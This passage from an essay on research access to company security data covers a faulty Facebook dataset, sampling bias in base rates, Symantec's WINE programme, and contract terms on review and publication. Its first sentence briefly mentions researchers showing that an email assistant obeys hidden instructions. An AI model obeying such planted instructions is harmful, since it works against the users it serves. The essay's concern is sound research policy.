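None of these measures gives researchers production data. A safe harbour lets researchers show that an email assistant obeys hidden instructions, but they still depend on the company to disclose how often its customers receive such instructions.

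### Control over data, questions and publication

Access is of little use if the data is wrong. In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had given misinformation researchers a faulty dataset. Facebook had told them the dataset covered all of its US users, but it left out about half, those whose activity did not reveal a clear political leaning. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

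The same mistake could distort a security study. Suppose one in 1,000 messages to half of a company's customers is malicious, and one in 5,000 to the other half. If both halves receive the same number of messages, the true base rate is 0.06%. A dataset that leaves out the second half would give 0.1%, which is too high by two thirds. Collecting more messages from the same customers would not fix the error, and researchers with no second source would have no reason to suspect it.

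The company prepares the data, and the researcher usually can't see how, so a result can be wrong even if no one acts dishonestly. Symantec's secrecy about its sensors created the same kind of risk, although nobody has shown that it led to a wrong result.

A company can also influence which questions researchers study. WINE's board included outsiders, which offered some protection, but Symantec still decided which data to collect and offer. A researcher who wanted to study attacks on Symantec's own products would have needed its cooperation. Academics who depend on a company for their next project may avoid such questions without being told to.

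Control over publication is easier to deal with in a contract. A company can reasonably ask to read a draft and remove passwords or customers' names. But if the contract sets no deadline for this review, the company can delay an unwelcome paper until its findings are out of date. If the contract also lets the company object to the paper's conclusions, the company can block publication.

### Why companies set limits

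Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Shou names three US laws that limit access to people's communications and notes that none makes an exception for research. By contrast, the US law on health records gives researchers ways to obtain data. Customers may also have agreed to share information on the condition that it is used only to protect their computers.

Companies also restrict access to protect trade secrets. A security company spends a lot of money collecting records of attacks, and a competitor could use them to improve its own product. Shou suggests letting academics use the data for research that does not compete with the company, and letting them own their inventions but not the data. This works less well in ML security, where a successful detector from a university could easily become a competing product.

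Openness can also help attackers. If Symantec had explained exactly when its sensors stopped sending reports, criminals could have timed their attacks to avoid the sensors. Access also requires money for computers and for staff to help visitors, and Shou proposes that governments cover the extra cost, since the public would benefit from the research.

On-site access addresses most of these concerns, but Shou concedes that it conflicts with openness and scientific peer review. A company could reduce the conflict by reviewing drafts only for secrets and within a set time, perhaps 30 days. It could also leave a frozen copy of the data with an outside body, so that the copy would survive a sale of the company, and let a second team run the first team's script.

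In the phishing study, for example, a second team could visit the company and re-examine the pages that the first researchers had rejected. The team could then publish how often it disagreed with the original verdicts, without the company having to release any pages.
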